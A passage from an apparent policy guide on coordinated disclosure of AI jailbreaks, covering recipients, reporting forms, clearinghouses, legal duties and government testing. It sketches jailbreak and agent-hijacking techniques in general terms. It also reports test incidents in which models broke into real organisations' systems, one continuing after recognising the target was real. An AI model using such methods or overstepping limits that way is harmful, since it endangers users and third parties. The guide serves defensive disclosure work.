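A single model can also appear in many products. People reach Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface, or other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers say they need to know the model's version and how the tester reached it to repair a flaw, but most reporting forms have a specific field only for the model's name. The access route matters because each product may have its own safeguards. A jailbreak that a developer's classifier blocks on its own website may still work on a host's service that runs the model without that classifier.

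### Deciding whom to tell

The risk that a jailbreak leaks during the embargo grows with the number of companies that receive it. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three recipients, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty. The 2% is made up for illustration. The tester can reduce the risk by warning many companies but sending the working prompt to only a few. A company that knows only that some unusual formatting gets past malware classifiers can't leak the prompt, though even that description would help a skilled attacker.

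The tester who found the formatting flaw in Heron 3, the fictional Northfield model, spends a day trying the method on other models. It works on a closed model from a second developer and an open-weight model from a third. A cloud company also offers Heron 3 to its customers, and hundreds of applications run on one of the three models. The tester should work out what each company could do with the information and send each one no more than it needs.

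| Recipient | What it can do | When to tell it | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the three affected models | Retrain the model or classifier, or release a safer version | First, all on the same day | The full report, with the prompt sent securely |
| Developers whose models resisted a short trial | Test their models more thoroughly | The same day | A general description, and the prompt if they ask and agree to the embargo |
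| The cloud host | Add a filter, watch for misuse or suspend the model | Once Northfield confirms the flaw, or after a week without a reply | A general description, and the prompt only if the host must test its own filter |
| Application builders and users of downloaded weights | Upgrade, add filters or limit what the model can reach | Usually at publication | The affected versions and advice on protection, without the prompt |

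The tester should tell the developers on the same day because they will share a publication date, and a developer that hears a month late has a month less to make repairs. If Northfield announces its fix before the others know about the flaw, attackers may try similar attacks on the other two models. But testing every model on the market before telling anyone would delay an urgent repair. A day of extra testing is reasonable for most findings. If somebody is already using the jailbreak to cause harm, the tester should tell Northfield immediately and test the other models afterwards.

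It is less clear when a tester should tell a host. Northfield already has contracts with its hosts and secure ways to reach them, so it can usually warn them with less risk of a leak. The tester can ask Northfield to warn them by a certain date and confirm that it has. Contacting the host directly makes more sense if the host runs its own safeguards or Northfield doesn't reply. A host may also compete with the developer or own part of it, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so its interest in the report may go beyond protecting customers.

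Most application builders can wait for the public notice, because there are too many of them to keep a secret. The exception is a builder whose product could do serious damage, such as an assistant that can change a hospital's records. That builder could restrict the assistant immediately without seeing the prompt.

Transluce, the non-profit evaluator, may also give details of a security vulnerability to other developers and to hosts of affected systems if it reasonably believes the vulnerability may transfer. It generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both agree to a longer period and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. It may refuse advance notice to a company that offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Withholding notice protects the tester but leaves the company's users exposed, so it would be better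 for a coordinator to deliver the warning.

### What users of open weights need to know

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little further training, so a jailbreak prompt adds little for an attacker with the skill to do that. The prompt is more dangerous to companies that have built a public chatbot on the model, because their customers can use it but can't change the weights. The same prompt may also work on closed models.

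The developer should tell users which versions have the flaw, whether a newer one resists it and what sort of filter helps. The warning should appear on the page where people download the model, since few of them will read the developer's blog. The platform that hosts the files can display the same warning. People who use modified versions are harder to reach, as others may have published those versions under new names. The developer can search for models that list its own as their base, but many modified versions won't list it.

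Disclosing a flaw doesn't require publishing the prompt that triggers it. Transluce sees particular reason to withhold dangerous details when the flaw affects open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch. This seems right for a prompt that produces dangerous instructions, as long as the warning is public. If the whole flaw were kept secret, companies that use the model couldn't protect themselves.

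### Who should pass on the warning

A tester who contacts every company directly can act the same day and control what each one receives, but this takes a lot of work. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, with different categories and rules. Researchers had asked the team several times where to report flaws that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often several places. The tester may also have to negotiate several publication dates, and signing one company's confidentiality agreement may make it unclear whether they can warn the rest.

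Developers could instead pass reports to each other. They are well placed to do this because they can work out why a jailbreak succeeded, test a fix and share examples for training classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare this to car companies sharing crash data from self-driving vehicles. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement, but it covers only the Forum's members, and a developer may not want to help a competitor or admit that its model failed.

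Outsiders can't tell how much members use the agreement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, but confidential sharing would leave little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they share, which they could do without revealing any jailbreak. Until they do, a tester can't assume that telling one member is enough. The tester can ask the developer which companies it will inform and by when, and contact the other companies directly if it won't answer.

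A coordinator can find the right contacts, keep the tester's name private and propose one disclosure date for everyone. But it is also another organisation that could leak the method, it may take time to assess the report, and it usually can't force a company to act. For a serious jailbreak, it is usually best to tell the most affected developers directly and ask a coordinator to reach the rest. A tester who can't get a reply from anyone should go to a coordinator.

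### CERT/CC's notices in 2025

CERT/CC handled both kinds of case in 2025. The first began when David Kuszmar, a security researcher, found a jailbreak that confused ChatGPT about the year. He told the news site BleepingComputer that he had tried to reach OpenAI and several US government agencies without success. He then reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which contacted OpenAI and published a notice in January 2025. OpenAI replied that it appreciated the report and was constantly working to make its models more robust, but it gave no date for a fix.

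In April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Kuszmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC credited both, described the methods in general terms, and considered each jailbreak minor on its own but more worrying because it worked on so many services. It wrote that various affected companies had sent statements and changed their services. DeepSeek acknowledged the report but regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture.

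The single notice saved the public from piecing together several companies' announcements. But customers can't tell from a general sentence about changes to services whether a particular chatbot is safe. A more useful notice would list each company's reply, the version it repaired, and how often the attack worked before and after the repair.

### How FLARE-AI works

The FLARE-AI website is meant to save testers from filling in a separate form for each company. Its eight-step form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the website blocks the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident,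 vulnerability or hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm would be a vulnerability.

In the second step, the tester gives contact details and identifies the affected systems. Later fields cover the flaw, how to reproduce it, its possible effects and any plans to publish. The website selects questions to suit the type of report and shows the relevant companies' policies, so the tester can check which ones the flaw violates. Six fields are compulsory, but a tester can fill in up to 30.

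In the last step, the tester downloads the report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The tester can send it personally, in which case the website need not store anything. Alternatively, the website can send it to recipients the tester chooses from dozens of developers, coordinators, security agencies and incident databases. The website suggests recipients based on the systems the tester named. A tester with a dangerous prompt should check these suggestions, because the people who run an incident database don't need a working jailbreak. The design includes access controls that give developers full details and databases only public information.

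Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of the reporting form to 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They asked security researchers in the group to use it to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers found ambiguous terms, questions with no "unknown" option, and nowhere to explain an uploaded file, and the designers corrected these problems. Among the experts, people who file reports wanted a short form, while companies that receive them wanted more information.

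This was a sensible test of whether people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster assessment or better coordination than existing channels. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. The system does not yet cover flaws that pass from one model to another through further training, so it doesn't solve the problem of modified open-weight models.

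Making reports easier to send may create more work for the recipients. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that many people might report the same flaw with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. The problem is worse when one person can send a poor report to a dozen companies at once. FLARE-AI also can't make a company reply. It passes on the report, and CERT/CC or the developer decides what to do with it.

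### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year from testers whose identities it had checked, under narrower confidentiality terms than developers now use. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with the leading developers' help, and outside specialists would verify dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, with an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. After the embargo, the tester could publish with credit and receive a reward funded by participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

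Simultaneous notice would be fairer than the present system, but developers work at different speeds. If Northfield fixes Heron 3 in a week and another company needs three months, Northfield may want to announce its success while the other company's users are still exposed. The clearinghouse could let Northfield announce that it had fixed a serious flaw but require it to withhold the method until the common date. The clearinghouse would also need a final deadline, or the slowest company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

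A more serious problem is that the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models at once. If it received ten a month and repairs took three months, a thief could steal about 30 that still worked. Cutting the average repair time to one month would reduce this to about ten. Developers already hold their own collections, and some would keep them, so the clearinghouse would be an additional target. Longpre and colleagues cite the risk of theft as one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

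The clearinghouse could encrypt each prompt so that only the staff handling it and the affected companies could read it, then delete its own copy after testing the fix. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it might also host shared datasets for training classifiers. If it received ten jailbreaks a month and kept them all for that purpose, it would have 360 after three years, and many of them might still work on old open-weight models. It would be safer for developers to keep the training data themselves and for the clearinghouse only to arrange exchanges between them.

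Identity checks would help keep out people who want to collect jailbreaks but would deter testers who fear losing their accounts. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymous reports. A clearinghouse has much less reason to check people who give it information than people who want to receive it, so it could accept a jailbreak from an anonymous tester and require identification only for a payment or for access to other people's findings.

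Some developers might refuse to join because of the cost, the published statistics or fear of lawsuits. The clearinghouse could still warn them, as CERT/CC does, but sending the full prompt to a company that hadn't accepted the embargo would be risky. A reasonable compromise is to send a general warning, offer the prompt if the company accepts the embargo on that one flaw, and later publish whether it took up the offer. This would let a company protect its users without joining.

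Rewards are harder to arrange. If members pay only for jailbreaks of their own models, testers have less reason to examine non-members' models. If members pay for jailbreaks of any company's models, they subsidise competitors. A foundation or government could fund rewards for non-members' models, but it would need to limit these to severe flaws.

The clearinghouse would also depend on money from companies that might dislike its grades. Contributions fixed for several years would make it harder for a developer to punish an unwelcome decision by leaving. Even with these protections, a trial limited to severe jailbreaks that affect at least two developers would be a sensible first step. CERT/CC or a similar body could run the trial, since a new organisation would need years to build the same contacts.

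### The Irregular incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google publicly dealt with the same problem, each at a different time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had run exercises in which models tried to find a secret on a simulated company's computers. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake let them online, and models from all four companies broke into real organisations' systems.

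Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-in by its own models on 21 July. The earliest incident was from April. In the most serious one, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later.

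On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident and mentioned that other developers had related ones, according to an account OpenAI (2026) published on 4 August. Meta confirmed an incident the same week. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients.

The problem had also affected Google, which had known since the end of July. Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google had decided that it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then broke the story, and Google confirmed it on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had contacted the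 affected organisations. Sabin also reports that Irregular attributed all four companies' incidents to the same security issues and had notified the "relevant labs" in late July.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told all four developers about the incidents. This seems wrong for Anthropic, which says it found its incidents itself and told Irregular. Constantin also argues that the separate announcements made one supplier's mistake look like four developers losing control of their models. That is largely fair, but the models' behaviour mattered too. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while Gemini stopped. Anthropic later hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents involving Anthropic's models, but that investigation may not explain what happened at the other three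 companies.

The case is weak evidence about how developers would handle a shared jailbreak. Nobody had found a way past the safeguards on a public model, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI had reduced their models' safeguards for the tests. Irregular could correct its own configuration without waiting for four developers to retrain their models, and it reported doing so weeks before Google's confirmation. The delay therefore doesn't seem to have left the original problem unfixed, and there was no secret prompt for an early announcement to expose.

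The case is better evidence about timing. Telling every developer did not ensure that all of them would inform the public, and they seem to have had no common publication date. Publication was faster in a separate case that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI on 3 August that an OpenAI model had gone beyond the limits of a test, and both had published accounts by the next day. With a jailbreak, a gap of seven weeks could be dangerous, because the first announcement might lead attackers to try the method on other companies' models before they are repaired. A tester who warns several developers should propose a common date in the first message and tell them that the public notice will name every affected company, including any that has not replied.

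## When and how to tell public authorities

An independent tester in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union usually has no legal duty to tell a government about a jailbreak. Reporting laws mostly bind developers, and usually only after a serious incident. But a tester who learns that somebody is planning an attack may have to report it. In the UK, it is a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that one believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. That would probably include a chat log in which a stranger uses a jailbreak to plan a bombing, though rarely a jailbreak alone.

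### What developers must report

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers a catastrophe that a model has helped to cause, deaths or injuries that follow from stolen weights or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not cover a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, so a developer that received a report like Barton-Cooper's today would not have to tell California that its model gives instructions for a chemical weapon.

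New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for similar incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. A jailbreak has to be reported only if it has led to one of these incidents.

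Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or devices in the EU to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Act probably covers a chatbot's phone app and the servers the app depends on, but not a chatbot available only through a website. A flaw like EchoLeak would not trigger the reporting duty unless somebody had used it in a real attack.

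Neither the UK nor the US federal government imposes a comparable duty for model safeguards. High thresholds spare officials thousands of reports about minor problems, such as chatbots swearing, but they also mean that a government will learn of a dangerous jailbreak before it causes harm only if somebody volunteers the information. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. A tester who reports such a jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect US officials to hear about it, and may want to ask when Anthropic will notify them.

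### China's two-day rule

China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products apply before any harm has occurred. A company must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Researchers in China generally may not publish a flaw before the company has a fix, and they may not share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in China could therefore report a flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI, but not to CERT/CC.

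An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4Shell flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the foundation that maintains Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a security partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The rules do not mention jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether a developer such as DeepSeek would have to report one to the authorities, but a tester should assume that it might. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported in 2023 that bodies linked to Chinese intelligence had access to flaws reported under the rules. If a jailbreak works on both DeepSeek's model and an American one, sending DeepSeek the full prompt could give those bodies a way past the American model's safeguards. The tester could first send DeepSeek a general warning, then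 send the prompt once the other developers have fixed their models. This would leave DeepSeek's users exposed for longer, which is a real drawback, but probably a smaller one for a jailbreak that helps with weapons.

### Official channels for outsiders

In the United States, the government's main testers of AI models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The center was renamed after a September 2026 order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government. The center's duties include voluntary testing agreements with developers, but not taking reports from the public. NIST's *Express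 Interest in Working With CAISI* offers outsiders jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits, which are of little help to someone who has a working jailbreak to report now.

CAISI may still be useful as a go-between, though it has no obligation to act as one. NIST has announced agreements under which CAISI tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, so CAISI should know whom to contact at xAI when a tester's emails go unanswered.

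The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports from anyone. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* directs people to VINCE, a secure website that CERT/CC's parent institute hosts, where they can report anonymously and still take part in the discussion of their case. CISA's list of technologies includes AI, but jailbreaks may fall outside the agency's legal authority. That authority covers flaws related to critical infrastructure that could help defeat a "security control", which US law defines as a protection for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Dangerous instructions from a model fall outside that definition, and CVSS scores don't cover them either. CERT/CC has still handled jailbreaks, including the two it described in April 2025, so VINCE is the best official route in the United States.

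A report through VINCE may also reach Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in section 2(d) of the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order puts the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check what they find and speed up patches. The White House announced it on 14 July, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) states that the clearinghouse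 had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws.

The order refers to software vulnerabilities, so it would cover a flaw that AI finds in a bank's software more clearly than a jailbreak of the AI itself. A law firm's guide, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), notes that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes. Gold Eagle may also be slow. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and without more, reports could wait weeks or months. A tester with an urgent finding should not rely on Gold Eagle alone.

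In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes reports of flaws in the government's own online services and helps organisations deal with serious cyberattacks. Neither appears to have a dedicated form for outsiders to report a jailbreak of a company's model, so a tester would have to write to a general address and ask for the right team.

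The EU has better channels for software flaws. Each member country has a cybersecurity response team that accepts reports from anyone, anonymously on request, and the Cyber Resilience Act allows outsiders to report flaws in products voluntarily. For a jailbreak, the AI Office is the more relevant body, although its confidential reporting tool is mainly for people who work with a developer. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, so a tester could also approach a panel member.

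| Body or law | Who must report | Deadline | Outsiders' reports on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Nobody | None | No public intake |
| CISA and Gold Eagle (US) | Nobody | None | Possible through VINCE, though their remit is software flaws |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | The public may report critical safety incidents |
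| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Check with the new state office once it opens |
| AISI and NCSC (UK) | Nobody | None | No dedicated channel |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the code | No dedicated channel for jailbreaks |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and devices | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Yes, if the flaw is in a covered product |
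| 2021 vulnerability rules (China) | Makers of network products | 2 days | Accepts flaws in products, but jailbreaks are unclear |

### Whom to tell first

Testers should report most findings to the developer before telling a government. The developer is the only party that can change the model, and it has the logs. A government that receives the report at the same time can do little except ask the developer about it. If the tester has made a mistake, the developer can point it out before an official acts on it. This order assumes that the developer responds, that nobody is using the flaw to cause harm, and that the flaw would give only modest help to someone who tried.

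A developer that hears first can shape what the government hears later. It may call the jailbreak narrow, score the capability gain as zero and tell officials only after the fix, when they can no longer check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to notify developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and a tester can do the same without one. Simultaneous notice makes most sense when the tester has confirmed a severe jailbreak that affects several companies, because no single developer can judge the overall danger. It also makes sense when potential victims could protect themselves. If a jailbroken model can find flaws in a common type of hospital equipment, CISA can warn hospitals while the developer is still training a better classifier.

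The same applies if attackers are already using the jailbreak. The developer can close their accounts within minutes, but the attackers may then move to another company's model. The police can try to find and arrest them but cannot block the prompt. The tester should contact both within the hour, without waiting to finish the baseline test.

A tester with a commercial interest should normally send the same report to the developer and the government at the same time. Suppose a cloud company finds a jailbreak in a model it hosts, and also sells a model of its own. If it tells only the government, officials hear only from a company that would profit if they restricted its rival. If it tells only the developer, people may later suspect that it kept quiet to protect its hosting revenue. Reporting to both in this way addresses these problems, provided the report discloses the company's commercial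 interest.

Testers should tell an authority before the developer when somebody's life is in immediate danger. A tester who discovers that a particular person is using a chatbot to prepare a poison should call the emergency services and then the developer. In the United States, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who is far more likely to understand such a call than whoever reads a developer's safety inbox. Going to an authority first can also be right if the developer seems likely to destroy evidence, but a tester needs more than a bad impression of the company to assume that.

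A more common reason to go to an authority is that the developer doesn't respond. CISA may publish a flaw as early as 45 days after the first attempt to reach an unresponsive vendor, even without a patch. That is reasonable for most software, but far too long to wait before telling anyone else about a universal jailbreak that gives accurate help with weapons. The tester should report a jailbreak like that to an authority as soon as the first reminder goes unanswered. For a less dangerous flaw, the tester should contact the coordinator first. Authorities can be unresponsive too, as David Kuszmar found when he tried several US agencies before turning to CERT/CC.

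A confidentiality agreement may complicate telling the authorities, since current agreements generally make no exception for governments. US trade secret law gives some protection to a person who confidentially reports a suspected violation of the law to an official. A jailbreak is usually not a violation, so a tester bound by such an agreement should get legal advice before sending anything, except in an emergency.

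### Leaks and hasty action

Telling a government usually means telling several agencies, and each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. The order that created Gold Eagle names four bodies that run it or advise on it. VINCE is also a tempting target for thieves, as Moussouris warned in Cybersecurity Dive, and the proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks would be too.

The Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack in November 2026 and had not disclosed what the attackers may have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is only weak evidence about Gold Eagle, which receives reports through a university's website, not the bureau's systems, but it is a good reason to send as little as possible. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know what the model can be made to do, but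 doesn't need the prompt that makes it do so. The prompt should go only to a technical team that has agreed to reproduce the flaw and has a secure way to receive it.

Companies that report may also face legal risks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that giving flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a company should check whether Congress renewed it and whether it covers jailbreaks. For individual testers, a notice is also a record of what they did. The June order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and a tester who reported trying a prompt injection on a stranger's mailbox would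 be describing something close to that.

Officials may also act before anyone has checked the finding, as they apparently did when they imposed export controls after Amazon's contact with the White House in June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a standing process to prevent this. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, try variants on other companies' models and grade the danger. The government would then match its response to the danger, from a simple patch to identity checks for users or, in the worst case, closing public access.

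This would be a clear improvement, mainly because someone would have to reproduce the jailbreak before anyone argued about what to do. It would not bind the officials who make the decision, as CNAS acknowledges, so a minister or president in a hurry could ignore it. The NSA, which would have a central role, might also use the jailbreak for other purposes. Until such a process exists, a tester can reduce the risk by writing to a technical body such as CISA or AISI rather than a politician's office.

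These are reasons for care, but silence also has risks. Other people may find the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. If the tester says nothing and the developer underestimates the flaw, nobody outside the company can warn the people it endangers. Officials may also hear a garbled version from a journalist or a competitor, and they are more likely to make a hasty decision when their only evidence is a rumour. A short, redacted notice gives them better evidence and avoids most of the danger of a leak.

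### Whether a government would keep the flaw for itself

Intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy, so a tester may reasonably worry that an authority will exploit a flaw instead of helping to fix it. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to agree or object.

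If government agencies cannot agree on whether to disclose a flaw, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations against how many people rely on the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. If the board chooses disclosure, an agency normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

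In 2023 the agencies disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which had been through the process in an earlier year. The government did not publish how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it disclosed most of them or only a few. A flaw kept secret can leak and be used in attacks. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for about five years when, in April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

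CISA states that flaws reported through its disclosure programme are exempt from this process, so no board votes on whether to keep them secret. That is a strong reason to report through VINCE rather than directly to the NSA. However, the exemption does not by itself forbid an agency that has seen a report from using the flaw before it is fixed. It is also unclear whether the exemption still applies once a report enters Gold Eagle, on which the NSA advises. The UK has a similar process under GCHQ, the intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of.

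How much this matters for AI depends on the flaw. A jailbreak of an American model is probably of little use to an American agency, because the developer can choose to supply a version without safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done for government testers. An agency would be much more tempted by a prompt injection that steals files from a foreign official's assistant. The equities process clearly applies to that flaw, because it is a conventional vulnerability. A jailbreak may not meet the process's definition of a vulnerability, which concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agency that discovered one might then not have to submit it for a decision or tell the developer.

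### What government testers found in 2025

Government bodies have found flaws themselves and passed them to developers without a public dispute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, in July 2025. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then found two new vulnerabilities in the released version. At first its team thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack, which feeds the agent hostile instructions, and got past those protections in about half of its attempts.

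In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer OpenAI's agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

From May to August 2025, AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It found several universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system, as well as settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to train its classifiers further. The two met roughly every week, and as OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, AISI attacked them again. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak,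 and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after the company released them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks that used false annotations, ciphers and harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the annotation flaw, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking that single method would have left similar ones open. The testers also built software that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

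Anthropic gives no repair times and no total number of flaws. OpenAI gives a time only for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which were partly conventional software vulnerabilities and so easier to patch. The biological safeguards took about three months of repeated testing and repair, which is probably a better guide to how long a serious jailbreak can take to fix. The developers wrote both accounts, published them on the same day, and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST endorsed the accounts and referred readers to them, but added no figures.

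Independent testers do not get the access and help that companies have given government testers. OpenAI gave AISI access to its unreleased safeguards and its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic gave the government teams its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding, and spoke to them every day at critical times. The work does show that a government body can hold dangerous findings and help repair the flaws without a crisis. The government teams had agreements, technical staff and a contact at the company before they found anything, which officials lacked when they had to react to an outside report.

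According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. A tester who reports a jailbreak to AISI may therefore be reporting one it already knows about, but the report is still useful because it shows that people without privileged access can find the method too.

### Writing the notice

A notice to an authority should fit on one page, because the official who decides what to do with it may know little about AI. It should open with what the tester wants the authority to do, even if that is nothing for now. An official who receives an alarming description without a request has to guess how to respond and may choose the wrong action.

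The evidence can be a short summary of the report sent to the developer, without the prompt. The tester should state whether officials can see the evidence for themselves, since a spoken summary is hard to verify and tends to grow more dramatic as people repeat it. The baseline comparison comes next and should name the other models and tools, so that officials can judge whether closing access to one model would protect anybody. Anthropic's comparison of Amazon's finding with other models became public only after the government had acted.

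The tester should state what is uncertain, so that the report neither understates nor overstates the danger. CAISI's experts at first wrongly judged the ChatGPT Agent flaws unusable, so a tester who fails to build an attack should write "we could not turn this into an attack" rather than "this is harmless". If the tester has not run the code a model produced, the report should say "the model wrote code that we have not run" rather than "the model writes working malware".

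The notice should include the developer's reply, preferably in the developer's own words, with any disagreement about severity. If the developer has not replied, the tester should give the date of each attempt to reach it. The notice should also disclose the tester's interests, including investments, contracts, competing products and any bounty that depends on the severity grade. An official who learns of an interest later may stop trusting the rest of the notice, even if the finding is correct.

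For the flaw in Northfield's invented Heron 3 model, the notice might read as follows.

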